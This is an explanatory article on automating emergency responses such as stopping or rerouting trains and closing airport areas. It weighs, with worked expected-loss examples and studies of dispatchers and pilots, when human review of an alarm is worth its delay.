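# Automated emergency response on railways and at airports: rerouting trains and closing terminal areas without human review

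## How control rooms handle emergencies on railways and at airports

Automated emergency response on railways and at airports is the use of equipment or software to stop or reroute trains, or to close and clear part of an airport, when something dangerous happens. Railways and airports are run from control rooms, where a few people monitor a large area through sensors, cameras and telephone lines. Machines already take some protective actions without these people's approval. Other actions require a person to decide, and the open question is how many of those decisions software should take over.

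Suppose a detector reports smoke at an underground station, and the next train is ninety seconds away. The dispatcher, who directs train movements from the control centre (British railways say "signaller"), can hold the train at the last signal before the platform, run it through without stopping, send it onto another track if there is one, or let it arrive as planned and carry people out. The alarm may be false. If it is real, some of these choices could make matters worse, since a train held in the tunnel may stand in the smoke. The time budget, meaning the time between the alarm and the last moment when action can still prevent the harm, is shorter than ninety seconds because the train needs distance to brake. Whether software should act before the dispatcher has looked at a camera depends on the action and on what the railway's equipment already does.

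### The layers of railway control

A train's stopping distance is generally longer than the distance its driver can see ahead (Pachl, 2021, *Railway Signalling Principles*). Drivers therefore depend on signals, and signals depend on equipment that detects where the trains are. The classic device is the track circuit, which runs a current through the rails of one section of track to a detector at the far end. A train's wheels short-circuit the rails and cut off the current to the detector, so the section is treated as occupied. A broken wire has the same effect, so this kind of fault stops trains instead of letting them through. On stretches without junctions, signals can work from this detection alone. When a train enters a section, the signal protecting it changes to stop without any action by the control room.

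Where tracks join or cross, signals stay at stop until a dispatcher or a program requests a route, which is a path through the junction. Before the signal clears, the interlocking locks the points (the movable rails that lead a train onto one track or another) in the right position, confirms that the track is clear, and excludes every conflicting route. Pachl gives the example of a small junction where a single line leaves a double line. It has five sets of points and twelve possible routes, and some of these routes lock out all eleven others. The interlocking applies the same checks whether the request comes from a person or from software.

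Automatic train protection makes drivers obey signals, which an interlocking cannot do. It sends speed limits and how far the train may travel from the track to the train, and brakes the train if it exceeds either limit. Intermittent versions send data only at fixed points along the line. If the dispatcher changes a signal back to stop after a train has passed the last data point before that signal, the equipment may not react until the train reaches the signal. Continuous versions, which work by radio or through the track, can send the change to the train immediately.

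The layers above these mostly run the service. Automatic route setting requests routes as trains approach, following the timetable. Traffic management software compares the timetable with actual train movements and works out changes when trains run late. The dispatcher supervises both and can take over by hand. Railway News' *The Umbrella System*, a trade guide to automatic train control, describes a strict ranking in which supervision software can request routes through the interlocking but cannot override train protection.

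Much of the railway acts without human approval, but its protective layers guard against other trains, wrongly set points and excessive speed. They would not normally keep the train out of the smoke. If the platform track is clear and the route is set, the train can run into a burning station with every layer working correctly. A person or additional software has to respond to the smoke alarm by using the signals to stop the train.

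Such software would send its requests through the interlocking. A mistaken request might strand a train or send it to the wrong place, but the interlocking would still reject a conflicting route. This protection disappears in degraded operation, when traffic runs under fallback rules because a normal safety system has failed. Pachl explains that if the interlocking cannot lock a route, staff have to secure the points themselves, sometimes by sending a maintainer to fit locks on site. They must also switch off automatic point setting before they authorise a train to pass the signal at stop, because the automation could otherwise move the points without the usual protection.

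### Who can close what at an airport

An airport has no single dispatcher, and who has authority in an emergency depends on where it happens and what type it is. These arrangements differ between countries. The United States has published its own in unusual detail.

The control tower decides which runway aircraft use, but only the airport's management (or the military operations office at a military field) can close or open one, according to *Section 1. General* of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for running control towers. The tower and the airport must agree on the procedure in writing beforehand, and the tower must keep a checklist for it. A controller who learns of a hazard reports it to the airport manager. If the manager cannot be reached, the controller is to publish a notice of the unsafe condition and inform the manager as soon as practicable, under the FAA's *Chapter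 3. Airport Traffic Control*.

In practice, the tower can act quickly because controllers do not clear aircraft to use a closed or unsafe runway. AVweb's *Closure Conundrums*, a controller's account of the job, also says that, as an exception, the tower may close the airport on the airport authority's behalf after a crash or when an aircraft is in serious difficulty. Still, runways have no equivalent of a railway interlocking. If a pilot insists on using a closed runway and the controller sees no danger to other traffic, the FAA instructs the controller to tell the pilot that the operation is at the pilot's own risk.

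Local rules can also tie a closure to a physical act. Sierra County's *Airport closure* ordinance lets the airport manager close all or part of the airport for fire, an accident or an obstacle. The closure is in effect only while an X with arms at least 20 feet long lies at each end of the closed runway. A program could send the notice in a second, but under a rule like this the runway would remain legally open until somebody put out the markers.

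The area beyond the security checkpoint has its own authority, a Federal Security Director from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), whom federal law places at commercial airports to oversee screening. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration* (2005), an audit for Congress, found that these directors could clear, close or secure facilities in certain circumstances, and could delay or divert flights. They had no police force of their own and depended on airport or local police to carry out such orders. At two of the seven airports the auditors visited, people had been confused or had disagreed about whether the director had the authority to take particular actions during an incident. Officials at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) told the auditors that in past exercises some directors had believed they were in charge of situations that were the FBI's responsibility.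 The TSA was already rewriting its guidance, so these findings cannot be taken to describe airports today. They do show how an action can stall after someone has decided on it, a problem that faster software would not fix.

Command across the terminal building depends on the type of emergency. Under planning guidance from the FAA (2009), the fire service is in charge of fires and hazardous materials, the police are in charge of hostage and weapons incidents, and the medical service is in charge of mass casualties that involve no fire or rescue work. The airport's emergency operations centre supports the commander at the scene, and can itself become the command post for bomb threats and hijackings. Air traffic control moves uninvolved aircraft away from the danger. Airport management coordinates any airport closure, and takes over the wider response once the immediate threat to life and property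 has passed.

A railway station under the terminal involves another organisation in the response. The airport can usually clear the concourse and shut the doors, but the railway's control centre directs the trains. In the smoke alarm example, if the airport evacuates the station and nobody tells the dispatcher, the next train will bring several hundred people into the space the fire service is trying to empty. A direct link between the two control rooms would help even if it carried only the alarm and people still made both decisions.

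### Stop, reroute, close, release

The phrase "automating the emergency response" groups together actions that differ in how easily people can undo them and in who gets hurt if an action is wrong.

Stopping a train is the easiest emergency response to reverse. A protective stop, meaning an automatic command that halts or slows a train to prevent harm, delays the train by some minutes if the alarm turns out to be false. The people on board bear most of the risk, both from hard braking and from where the train stops. The stopping place usually poses little risk on open track but more in a tunnel, where passengers may be far from an exit and may try to leave the train without help.

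Rerouting, which sends a train over a different track or to a different station than planned, becomes harder to do and to undo as the train gets closer. While no train is near, the dispatcher can cancel one route and request another. Pachl explains that on many railways, once a train is so close that cancelling the route would change a signal in front of it, the points stay locked even after the signal has returned to stop. Some railways then impose a timer before the points can move, while others require the dispatcher to make sure that the train has stopped safely. This prevents the points from moving under a train that cannot brake in time. In the smoke case, the dispatcher may therefore still be able to stop the train when it is too late to reroute it. After the train has passed the points, undoing the choice means reversing the train.

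Rerouting also moves the risk to other people. The interlocking prevents conflicting train movements on the new route, but it does not check whether the other station has room for a few hundred extra passengers or whether the smoke has reached it too. Whoever writes the rerouting software has to supply that information separately.

Closing an area is easier to reverse than evacuating it. Closing a gate keeps new people out, and staff can reopen it a minute later. An evacuation moves everyone already inside, and staff cannot quickly bring them back. When Dallas Love Field, which has a single terminal, evacuates, thousands of people gather outside the security checkpoints, according to Axios' *TSA protocols create security risks, experts say* (2023). That crowd could also be a target. Sheldon Jacobson, a researcher who helped develop the TSA's PreCheck programme, told Axios that total evacuation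 might still be the best option because the gravest threat is a bomb aboard an aircraft. His argument is sound when there is a real chance that someone has carried a weapon past the checkpoint, but evacuating for a false alarm endangers the crowd without making anyone in the air safer.

Release, the decision to let trains run again or to reopen a closed area, has the least time pressure, but a mistake puts people directly back into the danger. According to a guide to terminal incidents from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, secure areas almost always need fresh security checks after an evacuation. Flights may resume only when the airport's security coordinator and the TSA's director both agree. Only four of the 160 airport documents and plans studied for the guide explicitly discussed how to bring people back into a terminal. Most airports apparently assumed that they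 could run the evacuation in reverse, so there is often no written procedure to automate. A few minutes' delay before reopening rarely endangers anybody, so the case for skipping human review is much weaker here than for a stop.

### Human in, on and out of the loop

Engineers use three phrases to describe the human role in such decisions. The first, "human in the loop", means that the system acts only after a person approves. For example, traffic management software may propose a different platform for a late train, but it sends the request to the interlocking only when the dispatcher accepts the proposal. If the dispatcher is on the telephone and hasn't responded, the software doesn't send the request.

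With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Automatic route setting, for example, requests routes all day, and the dispatcher can cancel one that looks wrong. Pachl mentions that wrong routes occur through a dispatcher's mistake or a malfunction of the automatic system.

A human is out of the loop when a system acts and no person can intervene in time. When a train passes a signal at stop, for example, automatic train protection applies the brakes before anyone in the control centre has seen the decision to brake.

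Which of these labels fits a system can change within minutes, even if the software stays the same. A dispatcher who supervises automatic route setting can still change the route of a train that is ten minutes away. Once the train is close enough to lock the route, the dispatcher can stop it but can't choose another path for it without a delay. A claim that a system keeps "a human on the loop" therefore means little unless one knows which action it refers to and how long the person has to intervene. The theory of alarms and decisions covers how to work out whether a human check is worth the delay.

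### Fixed rules and systems that learn

Most automatic actions in these control rooms follow fixed rules. An engineer lists the conditions in advance, and the equipment does the same thing whenever they hold. In the interlocking, these rules are almost literally a table, with a row for each route and columns for the points it needs and the routes it excludes. Pachl explains that engineers can turn such a table directly into the wiring of a relay interlocking, a technology from the 1920s, or into the software of a computer-based one. Either way, an inspector can test the installation against the table row by row. Fire alarms that start a set sequence of messages and door releases also follow fixed rules.

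Other software plans or learns. A planning program searches through many possible timetables and picks one that scores well, so its designers may not know beforehand what it will propose. A learning system derives its behaviour from data, so the inspector has no table to read. De Donato, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in railways*, judged that widespread use of AI in traffic planning and management was "still in its infancy". They also wrote that the uncertainty and instability of some AI methods prevented certification under the safety standards of the time. The National Academies' *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Airport Industry* (2026) reports that most airports still rely on traditional systems. It lists summaries of incident logs and weather reports among the possible near-term uses of generative AI in operations centres, though staff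 would still have to check them.

The long safety record of automatic braking is weak evidence that a program could safely choose where to send a train during a fire. Automatic braking responds to a measured speed and a known limit, but the program would have to handle an unusual situation, for which past examples may be of little help. De Donato and colleagues describe this difficulty in software that predicts railway hazards, where the events are so rare that it is extremely hard to collect enough data to train a model properly.

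## When a human check is worth its delay: the theory

A dispatcher who checks an alarm before acting on it can prevent a needless emergency stop, but the train keeps moving during the check. Sometimes there is no time to check. When there is, the decision depends on how the harm from waiting compares with the harm from acting on false alarms.

### The time budget

A human review has to fit within the time budget, which is the time from the alarm until the harm would happen, minus the time the protective action needs to take effect. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, uses the same subtraction for faults at nuclear plants. Its timeline marks when the operator gets the alarm and the last moment when the safety system can start and still make the plant safe. The operator must do everything, from noticing the alarm to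 pressing the button, between those two points.

A train travelling at 200 km/h covers 55.6 metres every second. Braking at a steady 0.8 m/s², it takes 69 seconds to stop (its speed divided by the deceleration) and travels about 1,930 metres (its speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). If a dispatcher spends 30 seconds reviewing the alarm before the brakes go on, the train covers another 1,670 metres, which nearly doubles its stopping distance. Real trains need somewhat more distance because the command takes time to arrive and the brakes take time to build up force.

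Suppose a landslide covers the track 3 kilometres ahead of a train, which would reach it in 54 seconds at full speed. The train needs 1,930 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 35 seconds at full speed. It therefore has to start braking within 54 − 35 = 19 seconds, which is the time budget. The train can avoid the collision even though it takes 69 seconds to stop, because it covers less and less ground each second as it brakes.

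A 30-second review would overrun this budget by 11 seconds, and the train would hit the landslide at about 111 km/h. Even a one-second overrun would mean an impact at 34 km/h. Delay therefore does no harm until the budget runs out, but soon after that it does a great deal. ONR recommends varying the assumed timings in a safety analysis to check whether a foreseeable delay could make the consequences at a plant worsen this sharply.

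One alarm can have several time budgets. If the train that is 90 seconds from a smoky platform is running at 60 km/h and can brake at 1 m/s², it must start braking about 8 seconds before it would reach the platform at that speed, so the budget for stopping it is a little over 80 seconds. If the last junction is 50 seconds away and the points lock 20 seconds before the train gets there, the budget for rerouting it is 30 seconds.

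In guidance on fires at nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides the time a person needs into thinking time (detecting the problem, diagnosing it and deciding what to do) and the time to carry out the decision, which includes walking to equipment and fetching tools. If the total exceeds the time available, analysts must either assume that the person will fail or leave the action out of the analysis. The NRC also asks them to collect a range of times, not just an average. For example, if review times follow a bell curve with an average of 30 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds, about three reviews in ten would miss a 35-second limit, even though that limit is longer than the average review.

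*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes that people authorise an action in advance, rather than queue it for approval, when the decision window is shorter than a competent reviewer needs. Its test is to compare the median review time with the window. That test is too weak for emergencies, because if the median only just fits, almost half the reviews will be late.

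Nuclear regulators add a large fixed margin for human response. ONR expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, and plants to stay safe without human action for about that long. According to its guide, the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when many alarms are sounding and they do not yet understand the situation. The draft revision of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* keeps the aim of minimising human intervention in short timescales. Consultation on the draft closed in September 2026, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final version.

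On a railway, a half-hour rule would take people out of nearly every emergency decision. ONR accepts exceptions for simpler equipment, such as a crane, where the driver is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop. A dispatcher who only has to stop a train is in a similar position, though the dispatcher probably knows the train less well than the driver knows the crane. The comparison doesn't hold for a dispatcher who has to choose which of three stations to send the train to.

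### When review beats immediate action

Even if a review fits the time available, it may do more harm than good. Compare two policies for the same alarm. Under one, the equipment acts immediately. Under the other, a person checks the alarm and then either accepts it and acts, or rejects it. The comparison needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the alarm is real.
- M is the loss from a real emergency that gets no response.
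- F is the loss from acting on a false alarm.
- d is the loss that the review delay causes in a real emergency.
- h is the chance that the reviewer rejects a real alarm.
- f is the chance that the reviewer accepts a false one.

Immediate action causes a loss only when the alarm is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. With review, a real alarm leads to the loss d if the reviewer accepts it and M if the reviewer rejects it, while a false alarm still leads to the loss F if the reviewer accepts it. The expected loss is p(1 − h)d + phM + (1 − p)fF. Review is better when this total is smaller, which simplifies to:

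(1 − p)(1 − f)F > p[(1 − h)d + hM]

The left side is the expected loss that the review prevents by stopping needless actions, and the right side is the expected loss that it adds in real emergencies by delaying or mistakenly rejecting the response.

In this example, an alarm is real one time in ten (p = 0.1). Leaving a real emergency unanswered causes a loss of 1,000 units, and acting on a false alarm causes a loss of 10. The reviewer rejects 5 per cent of real alarms and accepts 20 per cent of false ones. The left side, the expected loss that review prevents, is then 7.2. If the delay causes a loss of 50, the right side, the expected loss from review, is 9.75, so immediate action is better. If the delay causes a loss of 5, the right side falls to about 5.5 and review is better. The two policies are equal when the loss from delay is about 23.

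Mistaken rejections account for 5 units of the right side in both cases, and speeding up the reviewer would not reduce that amount. If the reviewer rejected more than 7.2 per cent of real alarms, immediate action would be better than review even if review took no time.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gave a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the harms and benefits of the outcomes, and the prior probability of a failure. The inequality above applies the same approach to a person who checks a machine's alarm, and adds a term for the harm caused by the delay. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental predictions, also includes the cost of a human review and the expected loss from the reviewer's own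 mistakes.

A third option is to ignore the alarm. With the numbers above and a delay cost of 5, ignoring it is best when the chance of a real emergency is below about 0.2 per cent, review is best from there to about 13 per cent, and immediate action is best above that. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that the same three-band pattern minimises expected cost in medical screening, although its proof assumes that the human reviewer never makes a mistake.

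Unequal losses also change which alarms a busy dispatcher should review first. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that a system with a limited number of reviews gets the most answers right by sending people the cases with probabilities closest to 50 per cent. This assumes both kinds of error are equally bad. In the worked example, where a missed emergency is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, review reduces expected losses most when the chance of a real emergency is about 1 per cent, and the system should brake the train without waiting for review when the chance is 50 per cent.

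Software that is allowed to dismiss alarms may dismiss real ones, as a simulation from cyber defence shows. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested response policies on 73 attack cases from a two-day run. When a person reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. Under the automatic policy, a language model could isolate suspected attackers and close alerts that it classed as harmless. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes, but the defence contained only 17 attacks. Two of the model's 16 containment actions a day were against harmless activity. The paper attributes part of the shortfall in contained attacks to alerts that the model wrongly closed. A system that could act by itself but had to pass every other alarm to a person would not miss attacks in this way.

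The inequality depends on the assumptions that prompt action prevents all the harm in a real emergency, that injuries and delays can be measured on a single scale, and that alarms arrive one at a time, so none waits while the dispatcher deals with another. The calculation also averages over many alarms, so a railway that particularly wants to avoid a rare catastrophe would give M extra weight.

It also treats the reviewer's error rates as independent of the delay, although ten more seconds with a camera image should reduce mistakes. Ideally, the review would continue until another second added as much loss through delay as it removed through better judgement. Since the loss from delay rises sharply once the time budget runs out, the best time to stop will often be shortly before then.

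### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how rare the danger is as well as on how accurate the detector is. Suppose a smoke detector makes a million checks, 100 of them during a real fire. It sounds the alarm in 99 of those 100 checks and in 1 per cent of the others. That makes 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

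Cutting the false alarm rate to one check in 1,000 leaves about 1,000 false alarms. Real alarms then make up 9 per cent of the total, which is close to the value of p in the worked example. Real and false alarms become equally common only when the rate falls to one check in 10,000.

Engineers can move the alarm threshold to reduce missed fires or false alarms, but reducing one increases the other. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise, gives the best threshold. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that this depends on how common real signals are, how well the sensor distinguishes them from noise, and the ratio of costs and benefits. If there is one fire in 10,000 checks and a missed fire is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, equipment acting alone should respond when the sensor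 reading is at least 100 times as likely in a fire as without one. The detector that gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks falls just short, because its alarm is 99 times as likely in a fire. When it sounds, the chance of a fire is close to 1 per cent, the level at which a quick human check is most useful.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a machine and a human monitor as one detection system, and found that the best threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the two together. The best threshold for the pair depends on the person's workload and response to alarms, so having a person filter the alarms is not necessarily a reason to make the detector more sensitive. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites their analysis for the point that the pair may outperform a person working alone only if false alarms are fairly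 rare. When there are too many, people begin to ignore the alarm, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

A reviewer's willingness to believe an alarm can therefore change with experience. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the human monitor, too, as a signal detector, who looks for cues and interprets them using prior beliefs and the perceived harm from errors and from intervening. A dispatcher who has seen ninety-nine false alarms may reject the next alarm, so the detector's false alarm rate can raise h as well as lower p.

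The reviewer also needs evidence that the detector did not have, such as a camera image or a report from station staff. Sorkin and Woods allowed for the machine's and the person's errors to be partly correlated. A dispatcher who sees only the reading that triggered the alarm has little basis for rejecting it, so in the inequality f approaches 1 and the benefit of review approaches zero.

### How the answer changes with the action

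Because a stopped train is usually safe, the equipment can stop it first and leave the dispatcher to decide whether it may continue. The human review then does not delay the emergency response. This argument is weaker where standing still is dangerous, as in a tunnel fire.

Even when the alarm is real, the software may send the train to an unsuitable place, so the inequality needs another term. Suppose the software picks a harmful route in 20 per cent of real emergencies, a harmful route causes a loss of 300, and the reviewer catches half of these mistakes. With p still at 0.1, review prevents about 3 more units of expected loss. Review is then better even when the delay causes a loss of 50, a case in which immediate action was better without the new term.

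Software that counts only delay to the threatened train will miss the extra loss to people elsewhere. Rerouting also tends to leave less time for a decision, so human review is most useful where there is least time for it. If the train can safely wait, stopping it gives time to choose the route.

Closing a gate resembles a stop, but evacuation adds the risk from the crowd. If that raises the loss from a false alarm from 10 to 200 and the other figures stay the same, automatic evacuation has an expected loss of 180 per alarm, compared with 100 for ignoring every alarm. A review with a delay loss of 50 reduces the expected loss to about 46, so only review does better than ignoring the alarms. An alarm that justifies closing a gate may therefore be far too weak to justify evacuating a terminal.

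In a release decision, such as reopening a station, acting wrongly causes a much larger loss than waiting. If people returning to danger counts as a loss of 1,000, reopening with a 1 per cent chance that the danger remains has an expected loss of 10. A human check is worthwhile if it reduces that expected loss by more than the loss caused by the extra minutes of closure.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

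Better automation can make the person who checks it worse at the job. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* for process plants such as power stations, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can specify. The operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

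Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may be a beginner again when something goes wrong. But taking over is harder than normal work because the plant is already behaving strangely. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that those who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

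Monitoring is no easier. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge argues that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, Bainbridge calls monitoring it "an impossible task". The person cannot check its working in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, although the computer may have been installed because human judgement was inadequate.

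If Bainbridge is right, a railway cannot assume that its dispatchers' current error rates will hold after software takes over most of the work. The dispatchers may take longer to understand an alarm and reject more real ones. In the worked example, a rise in mistaken rejections from 5 to just over 7 per cent makes review no longer worth its delay.

The argument has limits. A loud alarm solves much of the problem of noticing, and a dispatcher who still directs many trains by hand keeps some skill and awareness of the traffic. Bainbridge's short paper draws on other people's studies and does not measure how much performance declines. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) restates the irony for AI, where people oversee systems that are supposed to overcome their flaws, but it also cites operators who caught automated errors and calls the research results mixed. Measuring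 the decline requires experiments on people who supervise automated systems.

Bainbridge's advice depends on the time available. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening first. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For cases in between, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until it needs no thought.

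That practice is expensive, and the most successful systems may need the most of it because their operators so rarely have to intervene. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the idea to the usual remedies, arguing that training, procedures, design and further automation can also enlarge the problem they are meant to solve.

### Stages and levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The model uses a ten-level scale for selecting and carrying out actions. The right-hand column below adds the role that each level leaves to a person.

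| Level | What the computer does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts it or chooses another |
| 5 | Carries out its choice if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
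| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop if there is time to reverse the action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | On the loop only if the person asks in time |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Usually out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts without any human involvement | Out of the loop |

Separating the stages makes it possible to speed up a review without removing the reviewer. When a smoke alarm sounds, software could bring up the right camera, mark every train nearby, calculate the time left for each action and leave the decision to the dispatcher. In the inequality, this lowers the loss from delay and should lower both of the reviewer's error rates. Automating the choice of action is a bigger step, because choosing between evacuating and waiting requires weighing the harm of a needless evacuation, which is not required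 to detect smoke accurately.

Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the scale, but if the dispatcher does not answer, the system acts only at level 6. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a classification by Baum and Laux that treats this as a difference in kind rather than degree.

Suppose the dispatcher fails to answer one alarm in ten, and a delay carries a loss of 5. At level 5, the system treats an unanswered alarm as a rejection, and the expected loss in the worked example rises from 7.3 to 16.5 per alarm. At level 6, the system treats it as an acceptance, and the expected loss is 7.5, compared with 9 for immediate action. A veto window therefore keeps most of the benefit of review when dispatchers are sometimes busy, as long as acting on a false alarm does little harm. If the action is a full evacuation, an unanswered false alarm would empty the building.

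The scale leaves out time, so a three-second veto window counts as level 6 even though few people could use it. A person also needs information to intervene, since a dispatcher who does not know that the software has stopped a train cannot correct that decision. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, requires automated systems to keep users informed of their operating mode, intent, function and output, and to warn them of failures.

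### When nobody knows the numbers

Railways and airports rarely know these losses and probabilities in advance. Real emergencies are too rare to give a reliable value for p, and people disagree about how many delayed passengers equal one injury. A calculation that looks precise could therefore rest on guesses that nobody has examined.

Any fixed alarm threshold contains the same guesses, even if nobody does the calculation. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on the allocation of donated kidneys, gives 1/(1 + r) as the best threshold for acting when wrongly failing to act is r times as bad as wrongly acting. Solving for r gives the ratio that an existing threshold implies. Stopping trains only when the chance of danger reaches 50 per cent implies that a missed emergency is no worse than a needless stop. A threshold of 10 per cent implies that it is nine times as bad,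 and a threshold of 1 per cent implies that it is ninety-nine times as bad.

This reply is sound but limited. A threshold reveals a cost ratio only if the system's percentages are accurate, meaning that one in ten of its "10 per cent" alarms is a real emergency. Many detectors measure smoke density or heat, and converting their readings into a probability requires the base rate of emergencies, which nobody knows well. An engineer may also have picked the threshold just to keep the number of alarms manageable, in which case the implied ratio describes the consequences of that choice but does not justify it.

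Break-even values reduce the need for exact numbers. In the first worked example, the railway only has to know whether the harm from the delay is above or below 23, and whether dispatchers reject more or fewer than 7 per cent of real alarms. In the evacuation example, review is better than immediate action even if the delay does as much harm as no response, so a better estimate of d would not change the decision. If plausible numbers fall on both sides of the break-even point, the railway can collect better evidence or adopt a cautious fixed rule, as the nuclear regulators did with their 30-minute rule.

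## Experiments on people who supervise automated decisions

Whether human review is worth the delay depends on how often reviewers make mistakes and how quickly they work. Researchers have studied error rates and response times in simulators and control rooms. Most of their experiments involve ordinary traffic or faulty software, and few resemble an emergency such as a smoke alarm at a station.

### Dispatchers and automatic route setting

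Automatic route setting has requested routes for trains on parts of the British network for decades, so researchers can study experienced supervisors. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2015) tested six dispatchers who had each worked at a large London control centre for at least five years. They used a training simulator that works exactly like the real workstation. Each dispatcher ran the same half-hour of traffic three times, once setting every route by hand, once using fixed routes that repeated for each train, and once using automatic route setting. Halfway through each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the dispatcher had to send trains around it.

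The dispatchers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored the running of the trains against the timetable.

| Method | Average workload before the closure | Average workload after it | Timetable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every route by hand | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Repeating routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| Automatic route setting | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

Dispatchers' workload was lowest with automatic route setting throughout, but it also rose most sharply after the platform closed. The average rating more than doubled, compared with increases of about a quarter for manual work and a third for repeating routes. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers needed extra mental effort to get back into the task. Human factors researchers call automation "clumsy" if it helps when there is little to do but becomes a burden when there is a lot.

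Scores were also highest and most consistent with automatic route setting. However, the difference between automatic route setting and repeating routes was not statistically significant, and two of the six dispatchers scored higher with repeating routes. Each score covers the whole half-hour, so it does not show how much the automation helped after the closure.

With automatic route setting, the dispatchers sat back and watched for six minutes in every 15 on average, compared with 22 seconds when they set routes by hand. After the closure, they sat up and watched about as closely as in the other runs. They also spent more time placing electronic reminders, which block a signal or a section of track. Reminders are meant to keep trains out of unsafe places, but dispatchers often use them to force the software into a different decision. People would probably use similar workarounds if they had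 no direct way to correct emergency software.

A closed platform is much milder than an emergency. Balfe and colleagues limited telephone calls because they might have hidden the effect of the automation, and avoided disruptions that required safety rules in case a dispatcher misapplied one. In a fire, dispatchers would spend much of their time on calls and special rules, so their workload could rise far more steeply.

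Observers sat with 21 dispatchers during real shifts at four British control centres, for 90 minutes at a time, and noted what they were doing every five seconds. On average, the dispatchers spent 48 per cent of the time just watching, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading. The share spent watching ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, although people at the same workstation handled almost identical traffic. The longest absence from a workstation was just under three minutes. That did no harm in normal running, but a dispatcher who was away could miss a 20-second veto window entirely.

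The software does not show which route it will set next, so dispatchers have to predict it from experience. In a questionnaire, they agreed that the software performed well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it did during disruption. Dispatchers who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted the software, knew how it worked and understood its decisions. They rated its competence no differently from those who intervened most, although competence is one of the main influences on trust in laboratory experiments.

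These comparisons used only 19 questionnaires. Comparing answers to 19 statements across three types of activity makes 57 tests, about three of which would look significant by chance. Nine did, so the pattern is probably not all chance, but any single result could be. It is also unclear whether understanding a system leads dispatchers to leave it alone, or whether leaving it alone without ever having trouble makes them feel that they understand it.

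### Approving an action and cancelling one

Aviation researchers distinguish "management by consent", in which the machine waits for approval, from "management by exception", in which it acts unless a person intervenes. These correspond to having a human "in the loop" and "on the loop", respectively.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this approach with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and every descent contained a conflict. In some descents the instruction itself had incompatible goals, while in others the aircraft's automation carried out a sensible instruction inappropriately.

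The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They did worse when the conflict came from how the automation carried out the instruction, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. Olson and Sarter (1999) explain in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* that their earlier survey had pointed to this type of conflict, which previous experiments had not examined. A railway equivalent would be a dispatcher who approves a new platform for one train without noticing that the software has also moved the train behind it.

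This weakens the case for human review of rerouting. In the earlier example with a delay loss of 50, review was better than immediate action when the reviewer was assumed to catch half of the software's harmful routes. Immediate action would be better if the reviewer caught fewer than about 40 per cent, and a dispatcher who has only seconds to look at a proposed route may well catch fewer than that.

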